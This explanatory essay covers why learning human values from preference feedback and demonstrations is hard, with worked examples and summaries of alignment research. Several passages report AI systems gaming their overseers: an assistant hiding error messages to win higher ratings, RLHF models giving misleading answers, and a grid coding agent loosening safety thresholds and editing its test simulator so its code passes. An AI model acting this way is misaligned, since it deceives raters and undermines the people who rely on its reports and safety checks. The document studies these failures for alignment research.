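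Suppose β is 5 and a question has a hundred possible answers. For 20% of users, one special answer is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. For the other 80%, the special answer is worth 0 and each of the others is worth 0.1. The special answer has an average value of 0.2, and every other answer has an average value of 0.08.

When users compare the special answer with another, the minority picks it 99% of the time and the majority 38% of the time, so it wins 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 38% ≈ 50% of its comparisons. Slightly adjusting the group sizes makes this exactly half. All other comparisons are also ties. If each user makes only one comparison, the results are indistinguishable from random choices, and the developer can't do better than pick an answer at random. This gives an average value of about 0.08 when 0.2 was possible, a ratio of 2.5.

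Choice probabilities don't fully reflect the strength of the minority's preference because they cannot exceed 100%. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the probability only four times as far from 50%. If each user answered many questions, the developer could tell the two groups apart.

Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

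(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. This is 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.53 for β = 5, and it approaches β/2 as β grows. More careful users therefore make the worst case worse, since choices with less noise contain less information about strength.

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits one set of scores to everybody's choices. An alternative, *Nash learning from human feedback*, uses no scores and looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in comparisons. The table shows how each method's distortion depends on β when β is large.

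| Method | Chatbot may give any answer | Chatbot must stay close to its original behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, at most on the order of β² | Grows at least exponentially with β, and has no limit for some ways of choosing which answers to compare |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per user | About β/2 | About β/2 |

RLHF can do so badly in the last column because the scores may be least accurate for the answers the chatbot is effectively choosing between. Suppose a tiny minority loves answer b, while everyone else likes c best and a slightly. If nearly all comparisons involve c, the minority's votes for b over c can give b a higher score than a. The original chatbot almost never gives answer c, and training may not change that much, so the chatbot effectively has to choose between a and b, and it chooses b, which is worthless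 to almost everyone.

Such populations are built to be as difficult as possible, and losses in practice may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then checked the results against other ratings. Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28 in the group it served worst. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced this to 1.08. Brodkey and colleagues also prove that distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite, but that knowing a user's group does not improve the worst case if the group reveals nothing about the user's tastes.

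These figures also depend on comparing one person's values with another's. If some users are more careful than others, the same choices can imply different strengths of preference. Using the same β for everyone leaves out this difference, so it is a normative assumption.

### Fitting scores that do not exist

A developer can fit Bradley-Terry scores to any comparisons, even if raters don't choose the way the formula describes. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with unlimited data, the fitted scores are the ones whose predicted choice probabilities have the smallest average divergence from the real ones. The average weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data.

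The scores therefore depend on which answers the developer chose to compare. In the dripping tap example, answer B came first because raters compared every pair equally often. If they had compared A with B three times as often as the other pairs, A would have come first by about 0.18, even though their choices between any two answers had not changed. Gölz and colleagues raise a similar concern about Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by Bradley-Terry scores and shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

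Pukdee and colleagues tested their result on two sets of simulated comparisons, only one of which followed the formula. Both sets had the same best-fitting scores, and the estimated scores moved towards these as the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the formula was right, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when it was wrong. Much of the remaining error in the second case was due to the formula, so more comparisons would not have removed it.

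They also describe a case in which the formula is guaranteed to fit. For each question, the winning answers come from one source and the losing answers come independently from another, for example from a good and a bad language model. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the good source's probability of producing it to the bad source's. The formula may fail if someone creates each winning answer by editing the losing one, because the two are no longer independent. Even when they are independent, a good fit shows only that the scores distinguish the sources, not that the good source produces what users want.

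Even where the formula fits, the comparisons have to link the answers to one another, directly or through other answers. If raters compare short answers only with short ones and long answers only with long ones, their choices don't show whether the short ones are better. More often the links exist but are weak. Pukdee and colleagues trained separate reward models on four public datasets, using 10,000 comparisons from each, and tested them all on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback, which covers general requests. The model trained on UltraFeedback picked the better answer 82% of the time, while those trained on two datasets that focus on safety did so 74% and 75% of the time. Another reward model had labelled the better answers in this test, so the figures measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

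### Raters who see only part of what happened

A chatbot that works with other software does many things its users never see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who judge an AI system by what they observe and what they believe about the rest.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add an instruction that hides error messages. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10 to the rater, a failure with an error message −10, and a failure without one −12, because she will find out later. If the log does not mention the installation, she thinks there is a 10% chance that it failed and the assistant hid the error, and a 90% chance that the assistant never tried, which would be worth 0.

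| What the assistant does | Average value as it looks to the rater | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0 | 0 |
| Installs and hides errors | 4.4 | −1 |

The rater estimates the value of a silent log at −1.2, so she estimates the value of hiding errors at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 4.4. RLHF would therefore train the assistant to hide errors, even though she is rational and answers honestly. Showing errors would look better to her only if she thought a silent log meant a hidden failure more than 83% of the time.

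Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*: the assistant gets better ratings by making raters overestimate its results. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which the assistant gives up some real value so that raters do not underestimate its results. For instance, it may print pages of detail that nobody wants to read because raters would otherwise suspect that it had done nothing. If what raters observe is fully determined by what happened, any behaviour that looks best to them without being best involves at least one of these problems, compared with a behaviour that is best but does not look best.

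Some evidence of this comes from language models. In an experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers after RLHF, a 48% increase. In a test of product advice, the model also made more unverified claims, used more empty rhetoric and vague wording, and more often misled people with true statements.

A developer who knew what raters believed could correct for it. But Lang and colleagues prove that some ambiguity may remain even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of those beliefs. When the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that it had. If x is the value of a success with error messages switched on and y the value of one with them switched off, her choices reveal only the average:

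0.9x + 0.1y = 10

Both values could be 10, or x could be 0 and y could be 100. In the second case the assistant should always suppress error messages. This ambiguity concerns what she wants the assistant to do, so it is more serious than the ambiguity from potential shaping, which never changes the best policy.

In other situations the ambiguity disappears. In the example with too much detail, the feedback and the rater's beliefs together determine how she values every outcome, apart from a constant. Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four small simulations where standard RLHF had failed. It produced the best behaviour in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck because the feedback had left the values ambiguous.

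The developer also has to find out what raters believe. A study with human participants in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) confirmed that people's preferences depend on what they think an AI system can do. A rater who expects a robot to walk perfectly may prefer a shortcut along a cliff, and the robot may then learn to take a path it often falls off. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modelling what raters believe about the features of an outcome that matter to them, which is easier than modelling their beliefs about everything that happened.

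### Can more labels help?

Some researchers have tried to state the limits of feedback as a single number. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats a person as a channel with limited capacity. She has a goal, forms a judgement based on it and then expresses that judgement as feedback. Let C be the most information, in bits, that the feedback can carry about her goal, and suppose that she has one of M equally likely goals. If a wrong guess counts as a complete failure, Cao's bound is

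error rate ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

This is a slightly simplified form of Fano's inequality. For 1,024 goals, log₂ M is 10. If the feedback carries at most 3 bits, the error rate is at least 1 − 4/10, or 60%. Reducing it to 10% would require at least 8 bits.

C is the capacity of one piece of feedback, and the bound applies to an observer who guesses a goal from that piece alone. Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot push the error below this limit, since the number of labels does not appear in the formula. But in Cao's dataset of many labels, each label concerns a new goal, drawn independently of the others. This would suit a service that has to guess what each customer wants from that customer's one answer. If customers' goals are unrelated, other customers' answers don't help, however many there are.

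When an assistant serves one person, her answers can all concern the same goal. If she answers different questions and her errors are independent, two answers can carry up to 6 bits and three up to 9. Substituting these totals for C lowers the minimum error rate to 30% after two answers and to zero after three. However, three answers can't identify the goal with certainty, because they carry at most 9 of the 10 bits needed. The full version of Fano's inequality gives a minimum of about 6.5% after three answers and allows an error rate of zero only from the fourth. The fixed 60% limit no longer applies, though actual error rates may be higher than these minimums.

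Cao also derives an upper limit on the error, which is meant to depend on the same capacity. The limit contains a term that can reach √(C/2), where C is the capacity in nats (about 1.44 bits each). For a capacity of 3 bits, this is 1.02, which is higher than any possible error rate. Knowing the capacity therefore does not by itself guarantee a low error.

The limit of 60% does apply to a single unchanging goal if all of the person's answers come from one fixed judgement. Suppose she answers only from an impression of what she wants, and that impression contains 3 bits about her actual goal. By the data-processing inequality, even a thousand answers to varied questions carry no more than 3 bits about the goal. More ratings do help if a rater skims each answer about the dripping tap and sometimes misses a step, because her errors differ each time. They won't correct the error of a rater who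 doesn't know that a worn washer can make a tap drip, because she will overlook the same fault in every answer.

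## How much information a safe objective would need

The number of bits an assistant needs about a person's goal depends on the task. A host pouring one drink needs only one or two. An AI system that runs an electricity grid will face situations nobody listed in advance, and its objective has to rank the outcomes correctly in all of them.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate the minimum information such a system's objective would need to be safe. The principal is a designer whose true reward function r* gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. An outcome is a complete history of what the agent observes. The principal can't write r* down exactly, so the agent receives a proxy reward r̂. It then learns how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest average proxy reward. The objective is *consequentialist*,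 meaning that it scores only outcomes. The theory doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly, for example by how closely they imitate a human engineer's.

In one of their examples, a utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing the number of power cuts and passing regular tests in a simulator. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. The designer could forbid both tricks once she knew about them, but there are too many possible tricks to list beforehand.

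The mutual information between r* and r̂ measures how much information the proxy contains about her goal. If the agent computes the proxy from a k-bit message, such as ratings, code or written principles, then k must be at least as large as this mutual information, by the data-processing inequality. Letting the message length vary with the goal reduces the minimum average length only slightly, by 23 bits for a proxy with 2.3 million bits of information about the goal.

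### What counts as a catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorant agent. The first picks its policy without any information about the environment or the goal. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and stay there, which is useless but harmless. They use the term *contemporary value* for the best average reward such an agent can achieve, because this is roughly what the designer has before she deploys any AI.

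The other agent understands its environment perfectly but maximises a reward function unrelated to the goal. For example, a superintelligent robot might maximise the output of a random neural network applied to its camera images. It would rearrange the world to produce whatever images scored highest, and the result would probably contain little that people value. The *primordial value* is the best average true reward from this kind of optimisation.

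Performance counts as catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a safety threshold between these two values. If the designer sets the threshold at the contemporary value, a grid's performance is catastrophic even if it runs only slightly worse than it did before the agent arrived.

### The minimum and its two factors

Let t be the safety threshold, and let the baseline q be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that goes with it. The *attainability* of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. To reach the threshold, the proxy must satisfy

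mutual information ≥ (1/p) · d(t, q)

where d(t, q) = t · log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) · log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q)).

The quantity d is the divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability t and one that lands heads with probability q. When q is very small, d is roughly t times the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. Identifying one safe outcome is not enough, because the agent may be unable to bring it about. If the agent works down a list of safe outcomes, it will try about 1/p of them before it finds one it can reach, so the proxy must contain information about that many outcomes.

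Marklund and colleagues also give a short proof for a simple case, which can be illustrated with a mushroom market. Suppose 1% of all kinds of mushroom are edible, and knowing whether one kind is edible doesn't help predict whether any other is. The kinds are divided at random among a thousand crates, and the market will open one crate. A cook doesn't know which crate it will be. She gives her assistant a ranked list of kinds, and the assistant buys the highest-ranked kind on sale.

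The cook wants at least a 50% chance of an edible dinner. If the list were unrelated to the facts, the top-ranked kind in any one crate would be edible only 1% of the time. A list that raises this to 50% must contain at least d(0.5, 0.01) = 2.33 bits about that crate. Information about one crate is useless for the others, so the requirements add up to at least 2,330 bits for a thousand crates.

Concentrating the information on some of the crates would not reduce the total. Naming a kind that is certain to be edible takes 6.64 bits per crate, so doing this for half the crates and guessing for the rest would take about 3,320 bits. Because d is convex, certainty about a few crates takes more bits than the same average success spread evenly over all of them.

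### Is the number prohibitive?

The table gives the minimum for a threshold of 0.5.

| Baseline | Attainability | Minimum information | Size as a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 2 | 4.7 bits | Under 1 byte |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,330 bits | 290 bytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits | 290 kilobytes |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in a million | 500 million bits | 62 megabytes |

A file of 290 kilobytes is about as long as a short novel. Collecting the same information through ratings would be expensive, but a company could pay for it. Each comparison carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, or 8.4 million if each is right only 80% of the time.

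Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they have much larger numbers in mind. They suggest that, for the coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But a terabyte is how much it takes to describe one history in full, whereas d depends on how hard it is to find any safe history. If one history in a hundred is safe, identifying a safe one takes 6.64 bits, however long the histories are. For d to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

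Such a baseline makes sense if we count every possible string of sensor readings, because almost all of them are meaningless noise. But an agent that knows what a working grid looks like doesn't need the designer to tell it that noise is not a good outcome. The theorem establishes that the two factors multiply, but not how large either is for a real task.

### Learning from similar outcomes

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns that one blackout is terrible learns nothing about a blackout a minute longer. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which the agent knows how outcomes divide into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable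 group.

They argue that this might not make the task much easier, because similar outcomes are likely to be reachable in the same circumstances. If the agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none of them, and its actions have predictable effects, the group is no easier to reach than a single outcome in it.

The conclusion changes if attainability varies within a group. Suppose a group contains a million histories, and the agent can reach each with a probability of one in a million, independently of the others. It can then reach at least one 63% of the time, and the minimum in the table falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits. Real groups presumably lie between these extremes, but the theorem does not show where.

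A single reliable fallback would have a similar effect, because the formula uses the most attainable group. For example, the agent could stop and hand the grid back to the engineers. If it could almost always do this, and the result always had the same value, the minimum would be only about 2.3 bits. But the value of stopping depends on when it happens, since handing back the grid during a storm may cause a blackout.

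The theorem also assumes that an outcome's value is unrelated to whether the agent can bring it about. In a real market, most mushrooms on sale are edible because sellers throw the poisonous ones away. People have similarly made bad outcomes harder to reach with locks, laws and circuit breakers. These precautions would lower the number of bits required, though a sufficiently capable agent might get round them.

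Finally, the agent in the theorem knows its environment exactly and finds the policy with the highest proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce, but they concede that companies usually stop training early and then freeze the system, so it isn't explicitly maximising such an objective when people use it. They leave open the question of when frozen systems are safe.

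### Optimising less, or correcting the objective later

A proxy with very little information can still be useful if the agent does not pursue it too hard. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that starts from a mixture of harmless, uninformed policies and shifts it towards those with a high proxy reward. The new probability of a policy is proportional to

starting probability × exp(λ × average proxy reward of the policy)

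This is the exponential rule of noisy rationality again, with λ measuring how hard the agent optimises. They prove that for any positive number of bits, however small, there is a proxy with at most that much information and a positive λ that together beat the contemporary value. They call this result *Goldilocks' law*, and its only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

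For example, suppose half of an agent's possible plans have a true value of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 0, and the other half have a true value of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 1. One plan in a million exploits a flaw in the proxy and has a proxy reward of 20 and a true value of −1. Choosing at random gives an average true value of 0.5. With λ at 0.4 the average rises to 0.516, but with λ at 1 the agent almost always picks the exploit and the average falls to −0.99.

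The law does not give the best λ, and a designer can't find it without measuring true value. The proof also uses a convenient proxy, a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus independent noise. If most raters share a bias towards worse plans, even slight optimisation of their ratings can do harm. In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping a model close to its original behaviour or ending training early, but both methods also limit how useful the model can become.

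The other mitigation Marklund and colleagues propose is to keep updating the proxy while the agent works. The designer can correct the agent's behaviour as she observes it, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it may learn what she wants from the environment. In the mushroom market, the assistant could phone the cook once the crate is open. She would then need to give it at least 2.33 bits instead of 2,330, because only one crate matters. Their theorem does not cover this case, since it assumes the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.

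### How many bits do human values take?

In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky argues that human values contain many independent facts that no simple rule generates. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people in many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, friendship, freedom, beauty and adventure. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could reduce this list to a single principle or write it as a page of computer code.

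He also argues that values are fragile. An AI system with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might produce none of its value if, for instance, the missing bytes specified that someone must be conscious to experience it. Training data may not reveal this requirement, because every happy life in the data belongs to someone conscious. In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Grace describes complexity and fragility together as the traditional argument for expecting alignment to be hard.

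*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* roughly estimates the size of human values at between 100 megabytes and a terabyte. The lower figure is based on how much parents or zookeepers must learn to care for their charges, and the upper figure on a library of 10,000 thick textbooks about medicine, sociology and related subjects. These are guesses about how much text a capable reader would need, so the minimum could be far lower.

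The same post disputes fragility. Most facts in a medical textbook are minor, so a doctor who knows 99.9% of them is usually safe, unless the missing 0.1% includes the fact that strychnine is a poison. This fairly describes human experts, who don't search for the cases where their knowledge fails. But an agent that maximises a proxy does, in effect, search for the proxy's errors, because an error that raises an outcome's score makes the agent more likely to choose that outcome.

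The number of bits also depends on what the receiver already knows. According to Asimov Press' *How Much Information is in DNA?*, a person's DNA takes about 4.6 billion bits to store on its own, but fewer than 120 million if the receiver already has another human genome for reference. Similarly, a reader commenting on the estimate for human values says that specifying them would take far fewer bits given a snapshot of the internet.

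### Few dimensions are not the same as few bits

Human values would be easier to learn if they varied along only a few dimensions. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that they do, because evolution could shape behaviour only through a small number of signals in the brain. The post applies Abbeel and Ng's formula to goals that are weighted sums of features. With a horizon of about 100 steps, the formula gives 20 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features and about 200 times fewer for 10 features.

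The 20 billion is enough to match a person's performance, but the post wrongly treats it as a minimum. The figure is so large partly because the calculation allows a total loss of only 0.1 over 100 steps, or 0.001 per step. The comparison between 10 and 1,000 features still illustrates why having few unknown weights would help.

There is some evidence that differences between people's preferences have this structure. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) breaks preferences down into separate directions, and the most useful ones tend to be among those with the most variance in the data. *LoRe* (2025) represents each user's reward function as a weighted sum of a few basic reward functions learned from many users, so a handful of comparisons can be enough to estimate a new user's weights. Specifying ten weights to a precision of 1% each requires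 only about 66 bits from the user.

But someone still has to supply the basic reward functions. A commenter on the low-dimensional argument points out that a language model may represent "elephant" as a single direction among its internal activations. Sending an alien the distance to move along that direction wouldn't explain elephants, because that number is meaningful only to a model that has already learned what elephants are. Similarly, a single parameter for goodness could control a concept that takes gigabytes to describe.

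### What pretraining already supplies

Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called *pretraining*. Much of this text records what people want, regret, praise and complain about. If a model has learned enough from it, a short message might point to human values without describing them.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measured how short such messages can be for other tasks by looking for the shortest program that achieves a given score with the help of a pretrained model. On school mathematics problems, the pretrained models scored below 30% at first, but a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised one of them to 72%. A program of 3,992 bits greatly improved another model's translations from English into French. Following instructions as well as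 possible took a program of a little over a megabyte, while pretraining had used terabytes of text.

The true minimum may be lower, because these are only the shortest programs the researchers found. The results show that a few kilobytes can bring out an ability that would take a very long description to specify from scratch. The results don't give a figure for values, because the researchers could check a sum or a translation against known answers, and there are none for what a person wants. An average score of 72% would also be a poor guarantee for an objective, since a strong optimiser searches for the cases where the objective is wrong.

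In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argues that language models have already made specifying values easier than Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected. GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as reliably as an average person, and anyone could ask it for its verdict. Barnett claims that developers could use the verdicts of such a model as an objective, not that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

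Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand better-than-human judgement from this objective. That seems right for ordinary use, but human-level judgement may not be enough for the optimiser that Marklund and colleagues have in mind. If a judge wrongly approves only one bad plan in a million, an agent that searches through a billion bad plans will find about a thousand that pass.

Pretraining changes what the theorem implies, though it does not contradict it. If we count the pretraining text as part of the designer's message, a few terabytes could easily contain the 2.3 million bits in the table. If we count it as knowledge the agent already had, the agent can predict the value of one outcome from that of another, so rewards are no longer independent and the theorem does not apply. In both cases, only the information in the objective the agent actually pursues matters. For example, reading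 books on ethics does not make an agent's objective safer if its proxy reward is still the number of tests passed.

The text a model was pretrained on also acts as a prior, and it may not suit the people whose goals the model is meant to learn. Reward models are usually built from pretrained language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma. One developer had trained a model from each family on the same human preferences. When the two models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest.

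Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models under identical conditions. The difference was largest at the start and shrank during training, but reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons. In a pair of models that other researchers had trained, it was still large after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserves abilities of the original model. One-word answers are a crude measure of values. Even so, two observers who draw different conclusions about the raters from the same record can't both be right, and here the disagreement came from text the raters never saw.

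Such text can also affect how a model behaves after further training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the text about AI in models' pretraining data, then trained them all on the same 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The models pretrained on more favourable accounts of AI were still better aligned than the baseline models.

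## Getting more information by changing what is observed

When an observer has learned all he can from one kind of record, he can sometimes obtain a different kind. He can ask better questions, watch the person in a different environment, or note how long she takes to decide. These changes provide some of the information missing from an ordinary record of choices, but he still has to assume something about how her goal produces what he observes.

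### Choosing the question

An estate agent wants to know how many extra minutes of commuting a client would accept for a garden. He thinks her limit is 5, 15, 25 or 35 minutes, each with the same probability, so he has two bits of uncertainty. He can describe a flat near her office and a house with a garden further out, and ask which she prefers. The *expected information gain* of a question is the mutual information between the answer and the goal:

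gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer once the goal is known

The second term subtracts the unpredictability that comes from her mistakes. The table compares four questions.

| Question | Limits at which she prefers the house | Gain if she never errs | Gain if 20% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, or house 20 minutes further out | 25, 35 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
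| Flat, or house 10 minutes further out | 15, 25, 35 | 0.81 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Flat, or house 40 minutes further out | None | 0 | 0 |
| Two identical flats | Not applicable | 0 | 0 |

If she makes errors 20% of the time, the agent expects her to choose the house 10 minutes out with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The entropy of her answer is 0.93 bits, of which 0.72 come from her errors, so he expects to gain 0.21 bits of information about what she wants. He asks the question with the largest expected gain, updates his probabilities and repeats the calculation. But if the only house for sale is 10 minutes out, he should ask about that one, even if another question has a larger expected gain.

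Good questions shorten the record he needs. They cannot distinguish two goals that lead to the same answer to every question he can ask, because every question then has a gain of zero. The calculation of gain also relies on his model of her errors. If she says yes to every house because she wants to seem easy to please, he will wrongly think he is learning about her limit.

### Changing the environment

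Observing a person in a new environment can separate goals that predict the same behaviour in the old one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone who always takes the shortest path through a maze to square x. She may care only about x, or she may also like another square, y, a little. The observer can find out by moving the walls. If she goes to y when it is four steps away and x is eleven, she values both, and the distances indicate roughly how much.

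An observer who can build any environment needs relatively few to estimate how a person values different states. Suppose there are 1,000 states, and the person always chooses perfectly. The observer first pairs up the states and lets her either stay in each one or move to its partner. Her choices halve the number of states that could be her favourite. Repeating this with the remaining candidates finds her favourite within ten environments, and another ten find the state she likes least. In each of the other states, the observer then offers her a choice between staying there forever and a gamble that leads either to the best state or to the worst. If she is indifferent when the chance of the best state is 30%, the reward of staying lies 30% of the way from the worst to the best. Seven more environments, each halving the range of possible percentages for every state at once, determine these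 percentages to within one point.

The total is 27 environments. So few are enough because the observer sees what she would do in all 1,000 states of each one. The 27 policies can carry up to 27,000 bits, while specifying 1,000 rewards to a precision of 1% takes only about 6,600. Only the unit and zero point of the rewards remain undetermined, provided she cares about something.

Few observers have this much control. In simulations where the experimenter could only add walls to a ten-by-ten grid and the largest reward was 10, even the best estimate from a single environment was off by more than 5 for at least one square. Amin and Singh therefore propose choosing each new environment to shrink the feasible set as much as possible. They prove that this rule needs only slightly more environments than the best possible strategy.

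Observing a noisily rational person in two environments can be enough to determine their rewards up to a constant, as *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows. With 100 states and 5 actions, there is one unknown potential per state in each environment, or 200 in total. The 500 rewards must be the same in both environments, which gives 500 equations. These equations determine the rewards up to a constant if the actions' effects differ enough between the environments. Observing two people with the same rewards but different discount factors can also work. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the condition in a form that a computer can check, which in this example is that 199 of the equations must be independent of one another.

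The condition always fails if some part of the environment, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including what the person does. She may love sunny days, but her choices cannot reveal this directly, because none of them makes the sun shine. Rolland and colleagues prove that in this case no number of environments is enough. An assistant needs to know how much she likes the sun for its own sake if it chooses where she will live, but not if it only plans her days at home.

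Two environments that barely differ are also of little use in practice. The angler who values a trout at 5 and a perch at −3, a difference of 8, fishes on 73% of mornings when half the fish are trout and on 71.5% when 49% are. An observer who overestimates the 71.5% by one percentage point will infer a difference of about 3 instead of 8. If only a tenth of the fish were trout in the second environment instead, the same error would change the estimate only from 8 to 7.7.

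All these results assume a known planner. Amin and Singh assume perfect choices, while Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues assume noisy rationality with a known β. Observing the person in a second environment partly tests these assumptions. If no reward function explains her behaviour in both environments, the observer knows that one of his assumptions is wrong, but not which one. For example, she may drive well in her home town and badly in a strange city because her planner has changed, even though her goal has not. Such a test also can't rule out a planner that reverses her goal, however many environments are added.

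### Which environment next?

Changing an environment is often easier than obtaining a demonstration. A robotics laboratory can easily vary an object's weight, for example, but needs a skilled operator to demonstrate each task. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore use information gain to choose environments. Their method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about whatever is still uncertain.

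They prove that after the first phase, the loss in the worst of these environments shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are. In a simulation with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as simple cycling did with 100. The advantage was much smaller when all the environments differed from one another to about the same degree. After 100 demonstrations, the worst loss in new environments was then 0.029, compared with 0.032 for cycling.

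The method often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A noisily rational person with nothing to gain wanders at random, which shows that she is indifferent between the squares she can reach. A real person might search the walls for a gap or sit and wait, and the observer would then infer that she likes walls or sitting. Villin and colleagues assume that the observer knows the level of noise, and they show that assuming the wrong level adds an error that more demonstrations do not remove. There is also a permanent error if the assistant later works in an environment where part of the reward matters but none of the available environments reveals that part.

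### Offering several answers

A short record is less of a problem if the assistant can offer several answers and let the person pick one. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) studies a learner that sees one demonstrated response in each situation and must then produce k responses of its own, of which only the best counts.

Suppose an assistant drafts invitations in either a formal or an informal style. Only one style is right, and the demonstrator uses it 52% of the time. To match her success rate with a single draft, the assistant must find out which style she uses more often. It needs about 1,700 demonstrations to have a 95% chance of getting this right. If it may offer two drafts, it can write one in each style and needs no demonstrations.

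In general, a learner that gives one response may need a number of demonstrations of order 1/ε² to come within ε of the demonstrator's performance. With two or more responses, the order is 1/ε, however poor the demonstrator is. If there are N candidate reward functions and the learner may fail with probability δ, then

(3 · ln N / ln k + 3 · ln(1/δ) + 1) / ε

demonstrations are enough. For 1,000 candidates, ε at 0.01 and δ at 5%, this is about 4,000 demonstrations with two responses and 2,000 with eight. The corresponding figure for a single response is about 99,000, ignoring constant factors.

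The person supplies the missing information later, by choosing a draft, so the assistant has not learned more about the goal from each demonstration. This works only if she recognises the best draft, and raters often overlook important differences. It also requires options that can exist side by side, whereas a self-driving car cannot take two exits and let its passenger choose afterwards.

### People who teach

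People may act differently when they know someone is learning from them than when they are just doing a task. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) treat this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn.

In one example, a woman values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers all values of θ equally likely. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two paperclips. The robot concludes that θ is above 0.5 and makes 90 more paperclips, for a total value of 92 × 0.52 = 47.8. If they both understand one item of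 each kind as a request for a mixture, she can make one of each, for a total value of 1 + 50 = 51. Her own items are then worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

She does better by doing this whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Her demonstration then carries 1.39 bits about θ instead of 1, because goals that used to produce the same behaviour now produce different behaviour. But she can teach only with the actions available in the environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the cooperative game takes place in a single environment, so the reward may still not be identifiable.

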